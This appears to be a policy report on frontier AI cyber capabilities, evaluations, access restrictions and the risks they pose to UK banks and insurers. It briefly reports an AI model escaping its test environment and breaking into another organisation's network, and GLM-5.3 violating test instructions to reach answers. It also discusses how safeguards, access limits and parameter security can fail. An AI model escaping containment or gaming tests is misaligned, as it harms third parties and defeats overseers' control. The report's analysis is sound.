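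A wide range of separate tasks still makes up only part of a practitioner's work. A professional who tests a company's security also has to get in, stay unnoticed, avoid breaking anything important and judge which findings matter. Neither AISI's ranges nor Anthropic's searches measured all of these. The authorities wrote of "cyber capabilities" in general, a term that covers far more than the tests did.

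### Speed and scale

AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones describes how much work the attack involves, not how long Mythos Preview ran. AISI charts progress on the range against tokens used. Converting tokens to hours would require knowing how fast the provider's computers produced them and how long the model waited for its tools.

Stephenson Harwood concluded from AISI's evaluation that tasks which took skilled people days can now take hours. That is plausible, but the range results alone do not establish it. Anthropic's records of elapsed time for the Linux exploits and for Opus 4.6's first Firefox flaw are more direct evidence, and METR found that models are faster than people on the tasks the models complete. The claim about speed was well supported for finding flaws and writing exploits, but less certain for the whole process, because people still had to check the results and a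 maintainer can need hours to assess a report that a model wrote in minutes.

Scale comes from running many copies at once. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The first Mythos Preview had a success rate of 3 in 10 on The Last Ones. At that rate, ten simultaneous attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. All ten could finish in roughly the time the slowest one takes. Ten people could also work in parallel, but someone would have to recruit them first.

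The formula is too optimistic for many real cases. Copies of a model often repeat each other's work, as they did in Anthropic's searches. Ten intruders in one company's network would also be much easier to notice than one, and after the first alarm a security team could block them all. Parallel runs work best when each copy has a different target. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers scale up faster against "soft" targets than against hard ones, according to the notes on its post.

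Irregular, which evaluates models' cyber abilities, observes in *Offense at Scale* that many companies have built their defences on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce. If attackers no longer have to wait for a specialist, the number of serious attempts could rise even if no single attempt is better than a specialist's. Banks therefore have good reason to worry about scale, whether or not models are more skilled than people.

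### The price of a completed attack

The £65 in the NCSC's post was the price of one attempt on the corporate range with Opus 4.6. In July, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with that model at roughly $85, which matches £65 at a realistic exchange rate of about $1.31 to the pound.

However, Opus 4.6 never completed the range in its ten attempts at that budget, so £65 bought an incomplete attack. The cost of a completed attack is the price of a run divided by the success rate, which can't be calculated when no run succeeded. Dividing £65 by Mythos Preview's success rate, which gives £217, would be a mistake because it combines the price of one model with the performance of another.

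Anthropic's list prices for Mythos Preview, which started at $25 per million tokens, were five times those of Opus 4.6. A run with Mythos Preview would have cost about £325 if the two models used tokens in the same way, as the table assumes. The table's last two columns divide the cost of a completed attack by AISI's two estimates of how long an expert would need. The result is the hourly cost at which an expert would be as expensive as the model.

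| Model | Finished the range | Cost per run | Cost per completed attack | Break-even hourly cost, 20 hours | Break-even hourly cost, 14 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | £65 | None completed | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | £325 | £1,083 | £54 | £77 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | £325 | £542 | £27 | £39 |

On the 20-hour estimate, the first version of Mythos Preview was cheaper than a person only if that person cost their employer more than £54 an hour, or about £92,000 for a 1,700-hour year. For the newer version, the threshold falls to about £46,000 a year. The model would compare better with outside testers, because companies that hire them also pay for the consultancy's overheads and profit. On these figures, the model is cheaper in many cases, but by a much smaller margin than a price of £65 suggests.

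The cost estimates are also very uncertain because they rest on three successes in ten attempts. The true success rate could be from about 11% to 60%, which puts the cost of a completed attack between roughly £540 and £3,000. At the 30% rate, an attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of at least one success would have to budget for nine attempts, or about £2,900.

The price of a run is the other weak point. Opus 4.6 cost $85 for 100 million tokens, which is less than a dollar per million and far below its list price. This is probably because a model rereads the same text many times during an attack, and providers charge much less for text they have just processed. Without that discount, 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500 with Mythos Preview, and the break-even cost of a person would rise to more than £300 an hour. But a successful run can stop before using its whole budget, so the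 successful runs probably cost less than £325.

Dividing by the success rate takes account of failed attempts, but several other costs remain:

- Someone has to prepare the attack, set up the model's tools and get into the network, where AISI's range begins.
- Someone has to check the result. A range confirms automatically that the model has reached its goal, but real findings need human judgement, as curl's security team found when it spent hours on five reported flaws.
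- A failed attempt on a real company may alert it, which costs an attacker far more than the tokens.

The human side of the comparison is also incomplete. AISI's estimate of 20 hours is for an expert who finishes, and it doesn't account for experts who fail or the cost of finding an expert.

The authorities' claim about cost is easier to defend for single skills. AISI's capture-the-flag attempts cost about $10 on average even with a large token budget, and Anthropic's Linux exploit cost under $2,000 for work that might take a skilled researcher weeks. In July, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17 per task on tasks it solved every time. That figure needs no adjustment for the cost of failed attempts, but tasks a model always solves are also likely to be easier.

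### The argument over the sentence

Others had made similar claims before the authorities did. Kendall and Jarvis had told businesses that models were starting to do work that once needed rare expertise. Anthropic had said its model was better than nearly everyone in the field, and Mozilla had judged it as good as the best researchers. Mozilla's opinion deserves the most weight, since its engineers had to fix the flaws the model found. But a model that matches the best researchers at finding browser flaws may still be worse than an ordinary professional at other parts of the job.

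Strong wording also has a practical defence. Banks need months or years to replace old systems, and AISI's estimates implied that models could handle tasks several times longer within a year. If the authorities had waited for a controlled comparison between models and people, their warning might have come too late to be useful. This is a good argument for warning early but a weaker one for using the present tense, because the authorities could have written that they expected models to exceed skilled practitioners soon.

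AISI drew narrower conclusions than the financial authorities did. In April, it declined to infer from its cyber range tests that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. In its 13 May post, it called evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact" and wrote of a "growing potential" for tangible risks. Two days later, the FCA and the other authorities told firms what the models could already do, without similar caveats.

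Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, came closest to rejecting the claim on the basis of a practical test. But he mainly objected that the model was no great improvement on earlier AI tools, which he considered very good. According to Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos Preview as "drama", arguing that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. If LeCun was right, Anthropic's model was less special than it seemed, but the authorities' point about low cost is stronger.

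Rebutting the authorities' claim therefore requires different evidence from criticising Anthropic. Someone would have to show that skilled practitioners still do better than the models on the tasks in question, which neither Stenberg nor LeCun tried to do.

The evidence available in May 2026 best supports a weaker reading of the sentence, that models could do many things skilled practitioners do, often faster and at far greater scale, and usually at a lower cost per task. The best models also solved isolated problems that AISI considers too hard for most practitioners, which supports a limited claim about skill. The evidence does not support the literal reading, that models exceeded a skilled practitioner across cyber security as a whole. The tests of complete attacks covered only undefended networks, and the cost saving for such attacks was uncertain.

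### Later evidence: Bailey's limits and the NCSC's wording

In a letter to Parliament on 9 July, eight weeks after the joint statement, Bailey, the governor of the Bank, gave a more qualified account. He cited evidence that leading models "still struggle to operate reliably, persistently and covertly" in tougher conditions outside a test. He also cited the limits of simulations and the cost of using the models at scale. He added that access to the most powerful versions was restricted to trusted partners, and that people seemed so far to have used them mainly to find and fix flaws.

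Reliability, persistence and stealth make up much of an attacker's skill. They also correspond closely to three of the weaknesses described in the NCSC's March post: inconsistent results, losing track of long operations and setting off alerts. Either Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still had those weaknesses, or Bailey was relying partly on evidence about older models. He did not identify his sources for the point, so it is hard to tell which.

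Bailey wrote that frontier models had already overcome constraints that once seemed important, and that further progress could quickly reduce those that remained. He did not withdraw the May sentence, but he summarised the problem differently, saying that frontier AI may materially change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. This summary keeps three of the four original claims but omits the claim that models exceed a skilled practitioner.

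The NCSC used similar terms in the autumn. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, describes AI as "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. This forecast is about people who use AI, and it could be true even if the AI is no more skilled than they are.

Reports of real use give clearer evidence of speed than of superior skill. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, reported a June talk by Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations. Chichester said the UK government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find, so people could have found them too, given the time.

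In security tests that summer, models built by four companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) got into real systems. Martin (2026) says in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A skilled practitioner could do the same, so these cases are weak evidence of exceptional ability.

The claim about skill became stronger in December, when two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened network. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared the same day, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its description of the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". The step up is over earlier models, including those that the authorities had said in May already exceeded a skilled practitioner.

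## Who could use these capabilities

A model that can break into a network threatens a bank only if someone hostile can use it, as the authorities acknowledged in the joint statement.

An attacker could get such a model in several ways. The developer may sell it to everyone. If the developer sells only to selected customers, an attacker may gain access through one of them. The safeguards that should stop a public model from helping with attacks may fail. A thief may copy the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Or the attacker may wait for an equally capable open-weight model. How much each route mattered in May depended largely on how Anthropic and OpenAI had released their models.

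### Two releases, sixteen days apart

| Terms on 15 May 2026 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 23 April |
| Who could use it | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations | Paying users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex; software developers from 24 April |
| Price per million tokens read | $25, after free credits | $5 |
| Price per million tokens written | $125, after free credits | $30 |
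| Reserved for approved users | The whole model | Some advanced cyber functions |

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Anthropic's named partners. Anthropic did not name the other organisations in its announcement, but they all build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It hoped to eventually offer models of the same class to everyone, but first wanted safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards on a less risky model.

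OpenAI took the opposite approach. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) argued that cyber capabilities would spread widely anyway and that defenders should have them early. By 15 May, GPT-5.5 had been available to any paying user for three weeks.

Withholding Mythos Preview limited attackers less than it might seem, because OpenAI was selling a model that did similarly well on AISI's corporate network. The main obstacle to misusing that model was OpenAI's safeguards.

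### OpenAI's risk rating

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates the model's cyber security capability High but not Critical. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High. On 5 May it extended the rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its Instant models to receive it, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

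A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against that standard by having it search widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, for several days at a time. The model found credible memory errors and in some cases gained limited control over the program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into control of the program. Mythos Preview had stood out at writing exploits in Anthropic's tests. The two models may have differed most in this skill, which matters most to an attacker, although the companies ran different tests.

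OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated network attacks, and it passed 14. One of the 14, which GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had failed, required the model to avoid detection and locked it out for a time if it set off too many defences. AISI's ranges had no such penalty. However, OpenAI counted an attack as passed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, and a real intruder rarely gets that many.

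The system card also contains an outside opinion close to the authorities' claim about skill. Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, found that it sometimes completed complex tasks requiring niche knowledge that "most expert cyber operators would not possess". Irregular made this judgement about some tasks and did not test people alongside the model, so the finding supports only the limited claim about skill.

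Irregular also judged that GPT-5.5 would significantly help a novice or a moderately skilled attacker, which would increase the number of people able to attempt a serious attack. Irregular still saw obstacles to using the model in real operations, because the model lacked ability in areas such as operational security (keeping an attack and the people behind it hidden).

### What OpenAI kept for vetted defenders

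OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing login details. It also checks conversations as they happen. A fast classifier picks out those about cyber security, and a second model blocks answers it classifies as high-risk. OpenAI may investigate, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly raise concerns.

OpenAI reserved two functions for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which verifies users' identities: large-scale automated vulnerability research and building exploits that combine several flaws. Anthropic had used the same kinds of work to show what Mythos Preview could do. Ordinary GPT-5.5 customers were therefore not supposed to get the capabilities that had caused most of the alarm.

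On 7 May, eight days before the joint statement, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. The default version had the standard safeguards. Approved defenders got a version that refused less often when they reviewed code, analysed malware or checked that a patch worked, but still blocked attacks on other people's systems. The third level, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, was a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure who needed to carry out authorised attacks on their own systems.

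OpenAI trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. OpenAI also gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals, so AISI's scores measure what the model can do when its safeguards do not get in the way. A member of the public should not be able to get as much from it. Such safeguards are not fully reliable, however, as AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 had shown and as Bailey acknowledged in July.

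### Unauthorised access and theft

Restricted access can fail too. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and an unnamed source, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group had reportedly not used the model for cyber security. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

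If that account is right, the intrusion did little harm, but it showed that limiting a model to about 50 organisations works only if every company that handles the model keeps intruders out.

Stealing a model's parameters would be worse, because the thief could run the model privately and unmonitored, and the developer could not withdraw it. OpenAI wrote that it protects its models' parameters with access controls, limits on data leaving its systems, and monitoring, but it did not publish any measure of how well these would hold up against a determined state. The Bloomberg report was about people using Mythos Preview, which can be done without a copy of its parameters.

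A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. After the joint statement, The Decoder reported that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. If such accusations are true, selling a model to the public can help a competitor build an open-weight rival, even if the safeguards stop every attack.

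### Real attacks known by 15 May

The main public case came from Anthropic. In autumn 2025 it described the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. In the consultancy's view, the AI had moved from helping hackers to doing the operator's job.

As in AISI's range tests, an AI did much of the work of an attack, but in this campaign the targets were real. The campaign took place months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which on average completed only half the steps of The Last Ones, so the attackers must have used an older model than those behind the joint statement. The case supports the authorities' concern about speed and scale, but it provides no evidence that an AI had outdone a skilled practitioner. It also suggests that attackers do not need the best model available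 to cause harm.

Manoj Nair, chief innovation officer of the security company Snyk, went further in OpenAI's announcement of 7 May, saying that attackers were "already weaponizing frontier models". Nair gave no example, and Snyk was one of OpenAI's partners.

None of these accounts described a criminal attack using Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. This is only weakly reassuring, because the models had been available for less than six weeks and victims often cannot tell what software an intruder used. In May, the tests were much stronger evidence of the new models' capabilities than any known attack.

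### Later evidence: how far open-weight models lag behind

AISI published its first analysis of the gap between open-weight and closed models in July. For each open-weight model, it looked for a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. In earlier tests, which it did not publish at the time, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for leading open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

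The lower figure of 4 months comes from tests of single skills. On those, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was 5 months behind on single skills, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a model 7 months older. The gap of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. Open-weight models also lag further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

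Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

The bigger difference for an attacker is that nobody can monitor the use of an open-weight model or withdraw it, which is also true of a stolen model. Anyone with the parameters can also remove many of the safeguards the developer trained into it.

If the 4-to-7-month gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The older gap of 6 to 10 months would put it between 7 October 2026 and 7 February 2027. AISI cautioned against this kind of forecast. Its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a gap measured before a jump could widen afterwards.

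### Later evidence: the arrival of GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview had done so on 21.

Zhipu AI launched the stronger candidate, GLM-5.3, in August. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The model reportedly beat newer American models on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, but did less well on other security and coding tests.

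At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help, and that Zhipu AI had released it without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in presenting open release as dangerous.

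The research group Epoch AI has less at stake than Anthropic, and its experiment supports Anthropic's point about exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and it used about $1,000 of computation. If a user simply visited a malicious page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

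This is closer to a real attack than Anthropic's April benchmark, which used a partial copy of Firefox without its sandbox. The published patches revealed where to look, so the result does not show that GLM-5.3 could have found the flaws unaided. For banks, the result means the delay between a patch's release and its installation is more dangerous, regardless of who found the flaw.

Epoch AI's broader measure is less favourable to GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks it first among open-weight models, but only level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Independent tests by Irregular also produced mixed results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some successes in multi-stage attacks, along with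 violations of the test's instructions.

These findings are consistent if GLM-5.3 had caught up in writing exploits but not in cyber security as a whole. In that case, a downloadable model matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits about four months after the original arrived, at the early end of the forecast. On Epoch AI's broader measure, a lag of 6 to 7 months would mean that a downloadable model matches Mythos Preview in October or November.

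Attackers may be able to find flaws even earlier than that. UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine public bodies used frontier AI to search the government's published code. They recorded 407 findings, including some they already knew about, for £13,000 in tokens. The exercise supported AISI's research showing that many models just behind the frontier scan code about as well as the best ones when they have a well-designed system around them. An attacker who only wants to find flaws may therefore not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

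### Later evidence: whether attacks followed

In early autumn, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that attacks had not become noticeably worse, as they should have if wider access leads directly to harm. He saw little public evidence of change and concluded that the world would have coped even if Mythos Preview itself had been open-weight in April.

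Lambert soon became nervous about his argument, though he still largely stood by it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, described a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures that some were calling "Black October". Disclosures are an ambiguous sign, because they would also surge if defenders were finding and repairing flaws faster. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit would still need to get people to visit the malicious page.

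Booz Allen Hamilton describes an incident in July in which an AI model escaped from its test environment, found new vulnerabilities and broke into another organisation's live network. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is much better evidence of what a model can do outside a simulation than anything that was public in May, but it began in a test and no criminal was directing the model.

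According to the same report, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen Hamilton argues in the report for more American investment in AI for cyber attack and defence, so it has reason to stress such cases. In the British government's exercise, the teams found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407 weaknesses.

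### Later evidence: wider access for defenders

Anthropic gradually let more people use its strongest models. On 2 June it added 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, to the original 50 or so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched a model called Fable 5 with cautious cyber safeguards and was planning a formal programme to decide who could use the less restricted Mythos 5. This was much like OpenAI's arrangement.

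In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, partly through security companies' products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also reports a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, and approved users have had one of the three since 6 October. Each level includes recent Mythos models.

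| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None for organisations |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

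Anthropic bans some uses at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Applicants have to prove who they are, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. By October, an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply to use a successor to Mythos Preview, though with tighter limits on what the model would do.

The original members of Project Glasswing are moving to the Specialized level. Anthropic says organisations at this level may test systems such as those that transfer money between banks, but it expects most critical infrastructure operators to need only Defense access. It reviews every Specialized application together with the US government, so a British payment operator that wants to test its systems at this level depends on a review involving a foreign government.

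## How the evidence was presented as a threat to banks and insurers

By 10 April 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called major Wall Street banks to a meeting about the model's cyber risks. On 12 April, Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic's latest AI model* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of urgent talks between the Bank of England, the FCA, HM Treasury and the NCSC. Two people briefed on the talks expected regulators to meet major British banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks.

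Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said publicly on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world", and that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). AISI had only just published its first results, so most of the public information about Anthropic's new model still came from Anthropic.

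### "Prepared" in April, a warning in May

CMORG, the forum of financial firms and authorities, met on 22 April. Its co-chairs, the Bank and the trade association UK Finance, then announced that the industry "is prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly". James (2026) reported that the members had also agreed that more work was needed, including using AI to strengthen cyber defence and exploring how to automate responses to attacks. They planned to meet again in early May with more of the industry. Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) led with the reassurance.

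The joint statement followed 23 days later, one day after CMORG's webinar for firms. The Bank had joined in calling the industry prepared, but it now told firms that they "need to take action" and warned that those which had underinvested in basic cyber security would probably become "progressively more exposed". The authorities did not mention the April announcement in the joint statement or explain the change of tone.

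The evidence became stronger between the two announcements. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 the day after the CMORG meeting, and by 13 May AISI had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview could complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The April announcement reassured the public about the industry as a whole, on behalf of a group that includes the industry's trade association, while the May warning told individual firms what to do. The two are compatible, because an industry can be prepared on average and still contain unprepared firms. But James's report mentions no test or measurement to support the word "prepared", so the April claim is hard to check.

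### Flaws exploited before firms fix them

The joint statement mostly lists actions, with little explanation of how a model's abilities would lead to financial losses. The Bank of England supplied most of that reasoning two months later, in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). This twice-yearly report sets out the views of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank committee responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole.

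The most direct route to harm is that attackers exploit a software flaw before a firm repairs it. To repair a flaw, the firm has to rule out a false alarm, judge how serious the flaw is, find out which of its systems and services contain it, and assign it to the right team. That team then has to fix the flaw, test the fix and install it without breaking anything else. As attackers get faster, the delay from each manual step matters more. The firm also has to deal with every serious flaw, because attackers need only one that it has overlooked.

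This route is the most closely connected to the evidence that was public in May. Mythos Preview had turned one publicly known Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day. If attackers can work that fast, a firm that takes three weeks to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that time.

The authorities advised firms to assess and fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate, but set no deadlines. In June, CMORG told firms that they may have to fix flaws in days rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

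### Systems that nobody repairs

Faster patching does not help with a system whose supplier has stopped issuing patches. A flaw that a model finds in such a system stays open until the firm replaces the system or cuts it off from attackers. When Mythos Preview appeared, experts already saw banks' older technology as a particular weakness.

The authorities covered out-of-support systems under governance and strategy rather than under vulnerabilities. They wrote that investment decisions should reflect the extra exposure these systems create, and that boards need to understand frontier AI well enough to set a direction. This placement makes sense because replacing a bank's core system is expensive and can take years, and a security team usually cannot decide to do it alone.

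Until the replacement arrives, a firm can limit what an intruder can reach. The authorities recommended controlling who has access to what, securing networks and protecting data, to reduce the "attack surface" available to a model. They also suggested that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can work at a similar speed to an AI-driven attack. AISI's tests lacked such protections because they used small, undefended networks. The results are therefore more worrying for a bank whose networks resemble those in the tests than for one with working controls and an alert security team.

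### One flaw at many firms

Banks buy much of their technology from the same suppliers and build on the same open-source components, so a single flaw can affect many of them at once. Even a bank with excellent security can lose a service when a supplier fails. The supplier may also shut the service down as a precaution, or be unable to help all its clients at the same time.

At this point a problem for individual firms can threaten financial stability. Disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and people might lose confidence in the system if they could not tell how bad the damage was. The Bank of England also warned about energy and telecoms, which banks need to operate.

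In the joint statement, the authorities asked firms to identify, monitor and manage the outside applications, software libraries and services connected to their networks. They also asked firms to be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that third parties report to them. This advice became more pressing a week later, when Anthropic published its count of candidate flaws in open-source software.

A firm can do little about the security of a large cloud provider, however carefully it lists its suppliers. For this problem, the UK has a separate Critical Third Party regime that gives financial regulators direct oversight of technology companies whose failure could threaten the sector. The regime was only starting to operate in the summer. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 14 July, Nathanaël Benjamin, a Bank executive director, said PRA staff would supervise the first four companies.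 Bailey acknowledged in his July letter to the committee's chair that smaller suppliers could fall outside the regime and still serve many banks.

### Outages without an attacker

Fixing flaws can also cause harm, because any change to a live system may go wrong, and a rushed one is more likely to. Benjamin told MPs that software upgrades are moments of greater risk, "not because of an attack but because of the effect of the upgrade itself".

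The authorities had hinted at this in May, when they asked firms to patch faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". By July the FPC had judged that patching could become a source of systemic operational risk, even in fairly benign scenarios (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026).

This part of the authorities' case depends least on disputed evidence. It requires only that models find many real flaws, which Mozilla's experience with Firefox had already shown by 15 May. It holds even if no model is better than a skilled practitioner or able to evade a security team, and even if criminals never obtain one.

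The last of the statement's five areas, response and recovery, applies whatever the cause of a disruption. The authorities referred firms to practices they had published in October 2025, almost six months before Mythos Preview. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), those practices came mainly from large, complex firms, but many of the principles also applied to others. The most advanced firms measured a disruption by the value and volume of the business affected as well as by how long it lasted. In July the Bank was considering whether some critical services needed more, such as a stand-in facility to keep a minimum service running, or the ability to rebuild systems from scratch in an isolated environment.

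### An illustrative backlog

A simple example shows how these routes interact. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that a bank learns of 80 new flaws a week and can test and install 100 fixes a week. It keeps up. AI tools then raise the number of new flaws to 150 a week. If a new flaws arrive each week and the bank can fix c of them, with a greater than c, the backlog after t weeks is

(a − c) × t

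If 150 flaws arrive each week and the bank can fix only 100, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 1,300 after half a year. If the bank fixes flaws in the order they arrive, a new one then waits 13 weeks.

The table adds a second assumption, that one fix in every 500 causes an outage.

| Illustrative figures over 26 weeks | Before AI tools | More flaws, same capacity | More flaws, double capacity |
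|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws per week | 80 | 150 | 150 |
| Fixes the bank can install per week | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Backlog at the end | 0 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Outages caused by fixes | about 4 | about 5 | about 8 |

If the bank doubles its capacity, it avoids the backlog, but its fixes cause nearly twice as many outages as before. If hurried testing also doubled the failure rate, to one fix in 250, there would be about 16 outages. The bank has to improve its testing as well as its speed.

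Even if the surge were temporary and the flow of new flaws fell back to 80 a week after half a year, a bank with the original capacity would cut its backlog by only 20 a week and need another 65 weeks to clear it. The Bank of England advised firms to plan for more flaws and faster patching as a lasting condition, rather than count on the surge being temporary.

A sensible bank would fix the most severe flaws first. If only 15 of the 150 were severe, it could fix those in the week they arrived and let the others wait. This is why the authorities asked firms to prioritise. But prioritising works only if the severity ratings are right, and outside reviewers later failed to confirm more than a third of the high and critical Mythos Preview ratings they checked. Letting lesser flaws wait is also risky because attackers can combine several of them into one serious attack.

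The example is too pessimistic in giving every flaw its own fix, because suppliers often bundle fixes together. A bank that uses Firefox could deal with the 271 flaws Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview by testing and installing a single update. Banks therefore have fewer changes to make than the counts of flaws suggest. But the rise in the example is smaller than some real ones. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. In May 2026 it published 26, most of which it had found by using frontier models to scan its own code.

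### Insurers as targets and as sellers of cover

As regulated firms, insurers received the same advice as banks. Bailey told MPs that cyber attackers generally want either to disrupt a firm's systems, often to extort money, or to steal information. An insurer is a plausible target for both, because customers depend on it to pay claims and it holds large amounts of personal data, including medical records.

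Some insurers also sell cover against cyber attacks. The authorities did not address this second role in the joint statement. They mentioned insurance in only one sentence, which advised that firms, as buyers, "should also consider whether they have appropriate insurance in place". When the Bank repeated the May advice in its July report, it left that sentence out without giving a reason.

The danger for a cyber insurer is that many customers will claim at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in any year. It will pay £10 million a year on average. If the attacks are independent of each other, it will get more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years, so its costs are fairly predictable.

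Now suppose that 300 of the customers use the same cloud provider and can claim only if that provider fails, which has a 1% chance each year. The average cost is still £10 million, but about once in a hundred years the insurer has to pay at least 300 claims at once, a total of £300 million or more. That could ruin it if it has planned only for ordinary years.

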